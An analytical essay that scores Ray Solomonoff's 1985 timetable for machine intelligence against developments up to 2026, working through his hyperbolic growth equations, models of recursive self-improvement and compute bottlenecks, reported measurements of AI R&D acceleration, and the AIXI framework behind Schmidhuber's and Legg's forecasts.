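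Solomonoff's 1985 list contains no research on learning in neural networks, though he knew the subject well. His first publications, in the early 1950s, were among the earliest statistical analyses of such networks. Minsky had also started with neural networks, but recalled in 2010 that Solomonoff's symbolic approach to induction "completely replaced" his own older ideas about how networks could learn. In 1986, a pair of books popularised backpropagation, the method that engineers still use to train neural networks. A general theorist in 1985 should therefore have been watching neural network researchers as well as the students who left for expert systems.

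### The chain of dates

Solomonoff thought Milestone B could come anywhere from 1 to 50 years after 1985, but that 2 to 25 years was much more likely. (The notes to one online copy of the essay mistakenly count from Milestone A, in 1956.) C and D might follow in as little as five or ten years, and E "only a few years more" after that. Building ten thousand copies of the E machine, to match the computer science community, would take about another ten years. The last step, to G, would take about eleven years, which he calculated from a set of growth equations.

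If "a few years" means three to five, the likelier range for B gives the following dates.

| Milestone | Interval | Likelier dates | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 to 25 years after 1985 | 1987–2010 | No agreed theory |
| C | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 | Reached by the mid-2020s |
| D | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 | Mostly reached in the early 2020s |
| E | 3 to 5 years after C and D | 1995–2025 | Reached in mathematics and programming; harder to judge elsewhere |
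| F | About 10 years after E | 2005–2035 | Not reached |
| G | About 11 years after F | 2016–2046 | Not reached |

The range for E is 30 years wide, and 23 of those years come from B. Solomonoff was fairly confident about how long each later step would take and very unsure when the sequence would start. He already held a similar view in the 1960s, when he felt that "the realization of artificial intelligence will be a sudden occurrence" (quoted in Dowe 2013, *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*).

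Solomonoff gave no medians. If his central guesses were the midpoints of his ranges, which are about 1998 for B, 2006 for C and D, and 2010 for E, he was roughly fifteen years too early about the milestones that have arrived. The full ranges were much more accurate, since C, D and E all arrived within a few years of the end of theirs. Simon, by contrast, allowed ten years for his chess prediction and missed that deadline by thirty.

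### Scoring the machines

Milestone D is the easiest to recognise. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, learned from an enormous range of English writing, and by the early 2020s they could answer questions about it and use it to solve problems. But Solomonoff wanted a computer to absorb a text "just as a human does", and the models still fall short of this. As Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) explains, developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. A released model can use a document in its input, but nothing it reads changes the weights. Storing documents where the model can search them helps, but the model still has to look them up.

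Milestone C has been reached, about five years after the end of Solomonoff's range. It requires a machine to do useful work on self-improvement, but not to manage the whole process. Mint describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 in which language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set went on to solve more than 70% of them. Lenat could not get this kind of self-improvement from Eurisko. AI systems now also write much of the software that engineers use to develop their successors.

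AI has also reached Milestone E in mathematics. The systems that proved famous open problems in 2026 did more than an ordinary mathematician could. Progress is harder to judge in experimental science and industry, where much of the work involves handling equipment as well as reasoning. Solomonoff limited E to the areas for which the designers intended the machine, so a strict judge could count it as reached for mathematics and programming alone.

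Milestone F has not happened yet, though it is easier to mistake for something that has. Solomonoff proposed reaching it by making ten thousand copies of the E machine, and companies can already run far more copies of a model than that. Hall similarly thought that once E existed, F and G would depend mainly on processing power. But Solomonoff defined F by the capacity of the whole system, and human researchers still choose most of the problems in computer science and direct much of the work. His range for F runs to 2035, so his forecast has not failed yet.

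Milestone B is the odd result in the table. It was supposed to come first and determine when the others would follow, but it is the only one of the first five that people can still reasonably say has not been reached.

### English without an agreed theory

Solomonoff described three ways of getting a computer to understand English. Linguists could supply grammars and meanings. Programmers could write systems that responded correctly to commands and questions, whether or not the systems "understood" in a linguist's sense. Or a teacher could teach a machine very simple sentences, then harder ones, as with a child. He expected a combination of all three to work best but called learning essential, because a word's meaning varies with context in too many ways to program by hand.

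He was right about learning, and others came to agree. Grace Solomonoff reports that at the Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, the language researcher Eugene Charniak said statistics had taken over his field "because it works". However, the models that reached Milestone D did not need the carefully graded lessons. Engineers trained them on huge collections of text that mixed children's stories, legal judgments and computer code.

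In his last paper, Solomonoff wanted to teach the machine algebra first, and then English sentences about algebra. He left out word problems because they typically need knowledge of the outside world. Language models developed in nearly the opposite order. They learned language and a great deal about the world together, and became good at mathematics later.

In his chapter for a 2011 conference in Solomonoff's memory, Hall had already questioned the order of the milestones. He expected engineers to build working AI by experiment before anyone had a proper theory, as they had with steam engines, so he moved B towards the end of the list. He found that the field lacked the ability to analyse a design for a learning machine and predict how well it would perform. He also doubted that C and D were separate achievements, since people learn most of what they know from others. He thought a program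 that could learn from humanity's written record might well arrive in the coming decade, or else in the 2020s. This was a very good forecast, and he made it by assuming that a lack of theory would not hold up progress.

The present state of theory supports Hall's order. In 2026 Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a future theory of deep learning, still wrote that there is "no unified scientific framework" to explain why or how neural networks perform so well, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago. They hope a mature theory will provide, among other things, tools for predicting how the choice of training data affects the result, which is close to what Hall found missing. If Milestone B means an explanation of this kind, D and much of E came before it, so Solomonoff had the order wrong.

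Solomonoff conceded that something "superficially like Milestone E" might be possible without a general theory, and gave the fifth-generation project as the example. Expert systems imitated conscious reasoning. He saw no difficulty if the unconscious mind worked in much the same way, but if it worked differently, as many people suspected, they would have serious limitations. Hall agreed that expert systems were seriously limited.

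Solomonoff's timetable fails even with this concession. Language models reached their abilities by learning, which he considered essential, so they are not the kind of exception he had in mind. "Superficially" is also an unfair description of a machine that proves new theorems, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain how the machine found it.

### Was large-scale learning the theory he meant?

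On a more generous reading of Milestone B, the general method may be large-scale learning itself, in which engineers train a big neural network to predict varied data, then reward it for solving problems, and keep adding data and compute. If so, B arrived before D, as Solomonoff predicted.

His later writing gives this some support. In the abstract for a 2006 lecture, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he said that researchers already had "a good enough understanding of machine learning" for AI to begin speeding up its own progress. In his last paper he listed ways to design training sequences, update the machine's probabilities and measure its learning, and said they were adequate for designing a true AGI. He gave a recipe but no proof that the machine would become intelligent within any particular time. If he considered that sufficient, it would be unfair to hold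 other people's recipes to a stricter standard.

The dates also seem to fit, but this is weak evidence, because a sympathetic reader who starts from the date of D and works backwards could find a candidate for B in almost any five-year period in the history of AI. If D arrived around 2022, then B, five to ten years earlier, should fall between 2012 and 2017. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2017.

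A mathematical connection is better evidence. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from a known result about a learner trained on sequences from many tasks. If it reaches the lowest possible average prediction error, it must behave like an ideal reasoner that weighs each task by how common it was in training and how well it fits the data so far. If the training mix weighted tasks as algorithmic probability does, the result would be Solomonoff's method of prediction.

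Real training never quite reaches the minimum, so Li and Teng worked out how much the shortfall matters. Let *w* be a task's share of the training mix, and let η be the gap, in bits, between the trained predictor's average loss and the lowest possible. On that task, the predictor's total squared error over an endless sequence satisfies

$$\text{total squared error} \le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

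With a gap of 0.01 bits, the limit is about 22 for a task that makes up a thousandth of the mix, compared with 11 if the gap were zero. For a task that makes up a millionth, the limit is about 11,000, compared with 22 if the gap were zero. Li and Teng proved that the extra error on rare tasks can be this large, up to a constant factor. But the average extra error, with each task weighted by its share of the mix, is only about the size of η. A model can therefore do very well on typical benchmarks and badly on an unusual task.

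This makes it reasonable to call large-scale learning an approximation to Solomonoff's theory, but the comparison has a large gap. Human text is not a sample of all computable patterns weighted by simplicity, so its *w*'s differ from Solomonoff's. Some researchers reject the comparison altogether, as in the 2026 paper *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, whose subtitle adds that self-improvement is not near unless machines can also build symbolic models.

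Solomonoff might have sided with the critics. In the 2006 abstract he wrote that feedforward neural networks, in which information passes once from input to output, worked well on the problems they were designed for, but that their lack of recursion severely limited their power. A transformer is feedforward while it produces each piece of text, but each piece then becomes part of the input for the next, and this loop lets it carry out long chains of steps. It is unclear whether this would have satisfied him.

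Solomonoff's four requirements are a fairer test than his opinion of one technique. Large-scale learning meets some of them better than others, and it does best on implementation. He expected large parallel computers to be the cheapest way to match the brain's capacity, and engineers train neural networks on such machines.

Models also clearly learn from data, but they only partly meet the requirement to learn from experience. During training, they improve by attempting problems and receiving rewards. A released model with frozen weights does not improve from the problems it solves for users, whereas Solomonoff's design updated itself after every problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers continual learning a central part of what is missing. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview,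 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

The same frozen weights also make it hard for a model to store new information, though researchers are making progress. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* (2026) describes a method from Google Research that gives a model periods of "sleep". The model holds new information in short-term memory while awake, then moves it into fresh long-term parameters during sleep and trains on examples it has generated. In one test it learned a series of new languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones, which models trained with the usual methods tended to forget.

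Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech tried a different approach. They invented news events for 2030 to 2035 and had one language model turn them into articles and questions for training another. After this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 54% with an alternative method. Updated models were sometimes worse at remembering exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better. Both methods suggest that engineers can meet the storage requirement, but neither was part of the systems that reached Milestone D.

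The remaining requirement is the ability to devise new concepts. The machines meet it at least in mathematics, since a system that finds an original proof has plainly devised something useful and tested it. But Solomonoff asked for a *theory* that covered how concepts are devised. His own design explicitly accounts for this by treating a concept as a piece of program that has proved useful and been given a shorter code. Nobody has an equally clear account of how a large neural network forms its concepts, and Li and Teng's result gives some reason to worry about how such a network will handle patterns that were very rare in training.

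Large-scale learning therefore matches Milestone B fairly well if the milestone means a recipe, but poorly if it means a theory. Reading it as a recipe preserves the order Solomonoff proposed but weakens his claim about the bottleneck, since building any machine requires first finding a method for building it. His claim was interesting because it suggested that progress in general theory would give advance warning of intelligent machines, but deep learning's developers found most of their methods by trial and error.

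Even so, Solomonoff's knowledge of theory improved his 1985 forecast in some respects. It gave him good reasons to expect expert systems to stall and to insist that a machine would have to learn English. It also helped him see that the largest uncertainty was when a general method would arrive, and he gave that step a suitably wide range. A forecast that extrapolated the expert-system boom would have been less accurate.

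By 2006 Solomonoff believed that the understanding he had been waiting for was already good enough, which would put Milestone B inside his original range. Adding his intervals to 2006 gives D by 2016 and E by 2021, each about five years too early. Anyone who had followed his advice about what to watch would have been looking at training sequences for algebra while the method that reached D developed elsewhere.

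## Solomonoff's growth equations: from one machine to the "infinity point"

Solomonoff estimated most of the intervals in his timetable by intuition, but he calculated the last one. Once machines matched the whole computer science community (Milestone F), he expected them to speed up the research that makes computers cheaper, which would make more machine researchers affordable. Good had described a similar loop in words in 1965. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in connection with AI self-improvement. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises so fast with size that the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date.

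### The two equations

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, part human and part machine, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on AI hardware. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff's equations are

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

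In the first equation, the community grows each year by the amount that year's money buys. In the second, the percentage growth of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double *x* every four years, which was his estimate of the existing trend.

To combine the equations, write the second as *dx/dt* = *Acx* and multiply both sides by *R*. Since *Rx* equals *dc/dt*, this gives

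$$R\frac{dx}{dt} = Ac\,\frac{dc}{dt}$$

The left side is the rate of change of *Rx*, and the right side is the rate of change of *Ac*²/2. The two quantities can therefore differ only by a constant, and the starting values make that constant *R* − *A*/2. Putting *dc/dt* back in place of *Rx* gives Solomonoff's result:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

The square makes the growth hyperbolic. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but here, once *c* is large, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. A year plus half a year plus a quarter of a year, and so on forever, adds up to two years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

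The time to infinity, *T*, is the integral of 1/(*dc/dt*) as *c* goes from 1 to infinity. If *R* is larger than *A*/2, it comes to

$$T = \frac{\pi/2 - \arctan\sqrt{a/k}}{\sqrt{ak}}, \qquad a = \frac{A}{2}, \quad k = R - \frac{A}{2}$$

and a similar formula with a logarithm covers smaller values of *R*. Solomonoff's printed figures are all slightly too high.

| Spending rate *R* | Years to infinity, as printed | Recomputed |
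|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

The errors are too small to matter. Surprisingly, the table shows that cutting the budget by 99% delays the infinity point by only 17 years.

For *R* = 0.1, the case Solomonoff used in his forecast, growth looks ordinary for a long time.

| Years from the start | Community *c* | Computing power per dollar *x* |
|---|---|---|
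| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 8.7 | 5 | 22 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite |

Without any feedback, *x* would have reached 2.5 after 5.3 years. Someone watching prices at that point would see them falling faster than usual but would have little reason to expect the infinity point within six years.

### From $100 billion to $10 million a year

To turn this into a date, Solomonoff needed to know when the community of machines would be affordable. At ten million dollars for each brain-equivalent, a community of ten thousand would have cost $100 billion in 1985. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending another ten million dollars a year from then on would add a tenth of the starting community's price each year, so *R* = 0.1 and the infinity point comes about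 eleven years later, near 2036.

The starting value is debatable. Solomonoff wrote that once the machine researchers equalled the human ones, prices would halve every two years instead of four, presumably because the total number of researchers had doubled. Yet his equations start with a community of 1 and a halving time of four years. Starting with 2 shortens the wait from 11.0 years to 8.4.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations predicted. He pointed out that when an infinity appears in science, the equations have usually stopped being valid before that point. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technology coming to lower the cost by several more orders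 of magnitude, but for anything after that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

He therefore claimed only a hundredfold growth in the eleven years, enough for Milestone G. The table shows that even this requires computing power per dollar to rise 8,700-fold in those eleven years, after a thousandfold rise in the previous forty. Together, the two rises come to nearly seven orders of magnitude, which is high for "several".

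Solomonoff admitted that his hardware price might be too low, but he also thought he had probably overestimated the size of the machine needed, by a factor of at least 3 to 10. Two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate well produce far more. Human scientists communicate mostly in words, while the parts of a single large machine could share everything in full detail. He expected the two corrections to partly cancel, and they would cancel exactly if each were a factor of ten.

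Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. If that were the budget in Solomonoff's equations, *R* would be roughly 2,000 at his 2025 price, and the equations would reach infinity in about six weeks. Much of the money goes on serving customers, but if only a thousandth went on machine researchers, the equations would still reach infinity in just over three years.

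The equations assume that anyone with enough money can buy a machine that does all of a researcher's work. No such machine exists yet, although machines already prove theorems and write most of the software at some companies. Lack of money is therefore clearly not what holds the process back.

### Theory drops out, and so do diminishing returns

Solomonoff based the first part of his timetable on a general theory of problem solving, but the part after Milestone E depends only on money and machines. It leaves out algorithmic probability and the possibility that the new researchers might find a better learning method, so only hardware improves. This is odd for a man who had spent his career on the mathematics of learning. The constant *A* comes from a price trend, so this part of the forecast rests on an empirical law and an assumption about how it would respond to more researchers.

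Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, however much they have already discovered. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence against this from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. If Solomonoff's equation had held for semiconductors, prices would have fallen faster and faster as the number of researchers grew.

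A small change puts diminishing returns into his model. Let each researcher's effect on growth shrink as *x* rises:

$$\frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac\,x^{-\beta}$$

With β = 0 this is the original equation. With β = 1, every doubling of *x* halves what a researcher contributes to the growth rate. Dividing *dc/dt* = *Rx* by *dx/dt* = *Acx*^(1−β) and integrating shows that *c*² eventually grows in proportion to *x*^(1+β). Substituting that back gives

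$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto x^{(3-\beta)/2}$$

Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the exponent exceeds 1, which means that β must be below 1. At β = 1 the growth is exponential, and above 1 it is slower still. With *R* = 0.1, the results are:

| β | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinity after 11 years |
| 0.5 | Infinity after 26 years |
| 0.9 | Infinity after about 147 years |
| 1 | No infinity; *x* settles into doubling every 5.3 years |
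| 2 | No infinity; *x* grows roughly as the square of time |

For forecasting, the value of β below the threshold matters almost as much as the threshold itself, which gets most of the attention in this debate. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 changes the date by fifteen years, and at 0.9 the infinity point is too far off to affect anyone's plans.

Solomonoff could not have looked up a value for β in 1985, because the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, which has the same exponent, dates from 1995. He could have noticed that his equation did not allow for research getting harder, but he would have had to guess how much harder.

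### Recent models put software in the loop

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a feedback loop that does not depend on cheaper hardware. AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms, and the improved systems then do the research faster. This loop could run faster than Solomonoff's because a company can install new software on the chips it already owns. Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of algorithmic progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

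They also examine two reasons it might stall. Training a new system takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of compute. They answer that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so the delays could shrink as research advances.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is about the second problem. The disagreement is over how well research effort can substitute for computing power. Adding machine researchers will keep helping if clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, but if every advance needs a large experiment, they will end up waiting for the same computers. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the whole job would go only 2.2 times as fast.

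*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more sweeping argument, based on the quantity of research effort. It estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because computing hardware grows 2.5-fold and models become ten times as efficient to run. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If the two were equal today, their total would be about 13 times as large in a year. From this, the paper argues for a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That is slower than Solomonoff's Milestone G, which he compared to a century of inventions arriving in one year. Both figures depend on how well extra effort turns into discoveries, which β represents.

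Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They add that friction in finite systems usually slows growth long before infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. The objection is right about infinity, but growth that stopped far short of it would still be dramatic. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The paper admits that these are guesses, but neither outcome requires growth to stay hyperbolic for long.

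Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats a temporary explosion as a normal case. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction that survives reviews, failed experiments and other delays, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. This *a* is unrelated to the one in the formula for *T*. A small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If the number is 1.2, an improvement can grow by at most about 20% per development cycle, however much money a company spends. As a line of research nears its limits, σ rises and the number eventually falls below 1 again.

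Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify a closely related condition. They add up the strength of every route by which better algorithms lead to still better ones, and progress keeps accelerating without extra people or compute only if the total exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calibration, meeting the condition would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15% compounds to about a fourfold gain and 9% to a little under two and a half. The estimate is rough and relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

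### What the companies measured in 2026

Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. Argon was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute. DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly sped up research as a whole.

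In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement (AI helping to develop its successors) with faster progress and better models. This sounds like a reversal, but he gave no measurement. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he did not explain how Google uses the technique and attributed much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier. His remarks cover newer models than the October figures do, but they are weaker evidence.

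The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

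METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

This estimate differs greatly from what employees report. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* says that in May 2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the typical respondent in a staff survey estimated only a fourfold gain in output. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated such answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and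 because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally, a loss that Burtsev's χ accounts for.

METR's result could be too high, because the index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result could also be too low if automation is spreading quickly. Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The two companies' figures conflict less than they seem to, since DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic, and the companies use different indexes and models.

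A doubling in the pace of improvement doesn't by itself show that Solomonoff's curve has begun, because the pace can also double and then level off. In his equations with *R* = 0.1, the pace doubles after 5.3 years, about halfway to the infinity point. But with β = 1 and *R* = 1, it doubles within two years and then levels off at 2.4 times its original value. Burtsev points out that fast progress does not prove self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress.

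To distinguish them, researchers need to know whether each new generation of AI raises the pace again, and how much of any rise would remain if staff and compute stopped growing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

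## Universal AI and the forecasts of Schmidhuber and Legg

Solomonoff's theory covers prediction, but an intelligent machine also has to decide what to do. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, combined algorithmic probability with planning to define AIXI, an ideal agent for any task that gives rewards. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research grant paid for Hutter's work, and Shane Legg, who studied AIXI for his doctorate, both later published forecasts of machine intelligence. Few people have known this theory better, and their dates look much better today than Turing's or Simon's. The theory may have helped them, so it matters how they arrived at those dates.

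### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI deals with its surroundings in steps. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. It doesn't know how the environment works, so its hypotheses are programs *q* that take actions as input and print percepts. At step *t* it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(r_t+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

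where *U* is a universal computer and *m* is the last step in the plan.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is algorithmic probability again, adding up the weights of all the programs that would have produced every percept so far and would go on to produce one particular future. The formula multiplies that total by the reward AIXI would collect in that future. Each Σ further to the left averages over what the environment might do, and each "max" represents AIXI picking the best action at that step. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and repeats the calculation.

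Suppose a machine has two buttons, and only two programs fit AIXI's experience so far. A 10-bit program predicts that button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. A 13-bit program predicts that A gives 1 and B gives 3. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so its probability is 8/9. With one press left, the expected reward is 1 for A and only 1/3 for B. With ten presses left, pressing A every time yields 10. Trying B once and then sticking with the better button yields 30 with probability 1/9 and 9 with probability 8/9, which averages 11.3, so AIXI tries B.

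AIXI does not need to be programmed to explore. It explores whenever the information is likely to bring more reward than is lost in getting it, which in this example means whenever more than four presses remain.

### What "optimal" means here

The main result, as Genewein and colleagues state it in *From AGI to ASI*, is that no agent can earn more expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments count for more. Another agent may still earn more in a particular environment. If button B had destroyed the machine, for example, an agent that never touched it would have done better than AIXI.

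*2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes another theorem by Hutter, about long-run performance. Some classes of environment are forgiving enough that an agent that starts out ignorant can eventually match the average reward of one that knew the environment from the start. In any such class, an agent that plans as AIXI does will also achieve this. A world with a fatal button isn't forgiving in this sense.

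The choice of universal computer also matters more for an agent than for a predictor. Enough data will correct a predictor's odd assumptions, but an agent's own choices determine which data it gets. If the computer's instruction set happened to allow a very short program for the hypothesis that pressing button B ends all rewards forever, AIXI would never press B, and so would never get the data showing that the hypothesis was wrong.

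### A score for every agent

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's criterion into a definition of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ runs over all computable environments, *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent scores well if it does well in many different environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

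This definition has the advantages of not mentioning people and of covering every task that anyone could describe to a computer. But the weights fall very fast as descriptions get longer. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe counts 32 times as much as one that takes 10, and one that takes 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If a realistic job takes at least that long to describe, nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments much simpler than any job. A different universal computer could give realistic jobs short descriptions, but then the score would depend on the choice of computer.

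Genewein and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to judge AI for use in our world. They use the score loosely, as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum on which AGI is a region and AIXI is the endpoint. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it is fairer to compare it with the procedure that trains a language model than with the finished model. A more specialised method may well beat AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks.

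Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Legg acknowledged in 2011 that researchers still disagreed about what intelligence was and how to measure it.

### From AIXI to a program that plays Pac-Man

AIXI is incomputable because algorithmic probability is. Limits on program length and running time make it computable, but the amount of computation is still impractically large. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. A computer that could test 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 40,000 years to go through the list once, and AIXI uses the result at every step. Planning requires further computation. With four possible actions and ten possible percepts at each step, there are about 10¹⁶ ways the next ten steps could go.

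AIXI also can't represent itself as part of its surroundings or reason properly about another agent like itself. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so it has no hypothesis in which the world contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension that addresses both problems by allowing for environments that contain other universal agents.

Around 2009 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built a version that could run, called MC-AIXI. It uses only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, instead of all programs. A technique called context tree weighting averages over every such rule up to a given length, giving simpler ones more weight, without going through them individually. MC-AIXI also samples possible futures at random and spends most of its time on the promising ones, instead of doing a complete search. MC stands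 for "Monte Carlo", the usual name for methods that use random sampling.

Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that when Legg described the program to an audience in London that October, it could learn to solve simple prediction problems and mazes in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. It could also learn to play tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors, and simple computer games such as Pac-Man. Its builders were teaching it draughts and planned to try chess next.

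One program learned all of these without any built-in knowledge of how to play them well, which was unusual at the time. But the problems were tiny. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a child can master it in an afternoon. In 2009, these results showed that researchers could turn the theory into a working program, but not whether human-level AI was fifteen or fifty years away.

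In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero used another approach to learn chess, Go and dozens of Atari games without being given a model of how they behaved. Like MC-AIXI, it combined a learned model of the environment with a selective search through possible futures, but its model was a neural network. The researcher David Silver worked on both systems, so some of the people building advanced systems knew the theory well. The resemblance doesn't prove that MuZero came from the theory, because learned models and tree search are both older than AIXI.

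### Schmidhuber's convergence

Schmidhuber wrote his chapter to mark 75 years since Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of mathematical proof, which he regarded as the start of AI theory. He thought a researcher could make an impact either by building a machine that does something new, such as beating the best human Go player, or by proving that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. Nobody would mind if the machine had no theory behind it, but he argued that theorems last for ever, while better heuristics soon replace old ones. He thought AIXI and related results were beginning to turn AI into a formal science.

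One of those related results shows how little an optimality theorem can guarantee. Hutter had found a single algorithm that solves every well-defined problem in at most slightly more time than the best method for that problem, plus a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the particular problem instance, but Schmidhuber admits that it may be huge, and the theorem would hold even if it were 10⁵⁰ seconds.

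His forecast combined this theoretical work with improvements in hardware and practical learning algorithms. Computers were becoming about 1,000 times faster per decade for the same price. He put the supercomputers of 2006 at 1% of a brain's raw power, so an increase of at least a million times would give those of 2031 the power of 10,000 brains. He expected theory and practice to converge and, with the faster hardware, to produce "rather general artificial problem-solvers". These would not be universal in the mathematical sense, but they would outperform most if not all people in many domains of commercial interest.

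Schmidhuber called this a trivial prediction because so many experts would agree with it. But most of the people polled at the Dartmouth anniversary conference that summer were far more pessimistic, although they were asked about a harder target.

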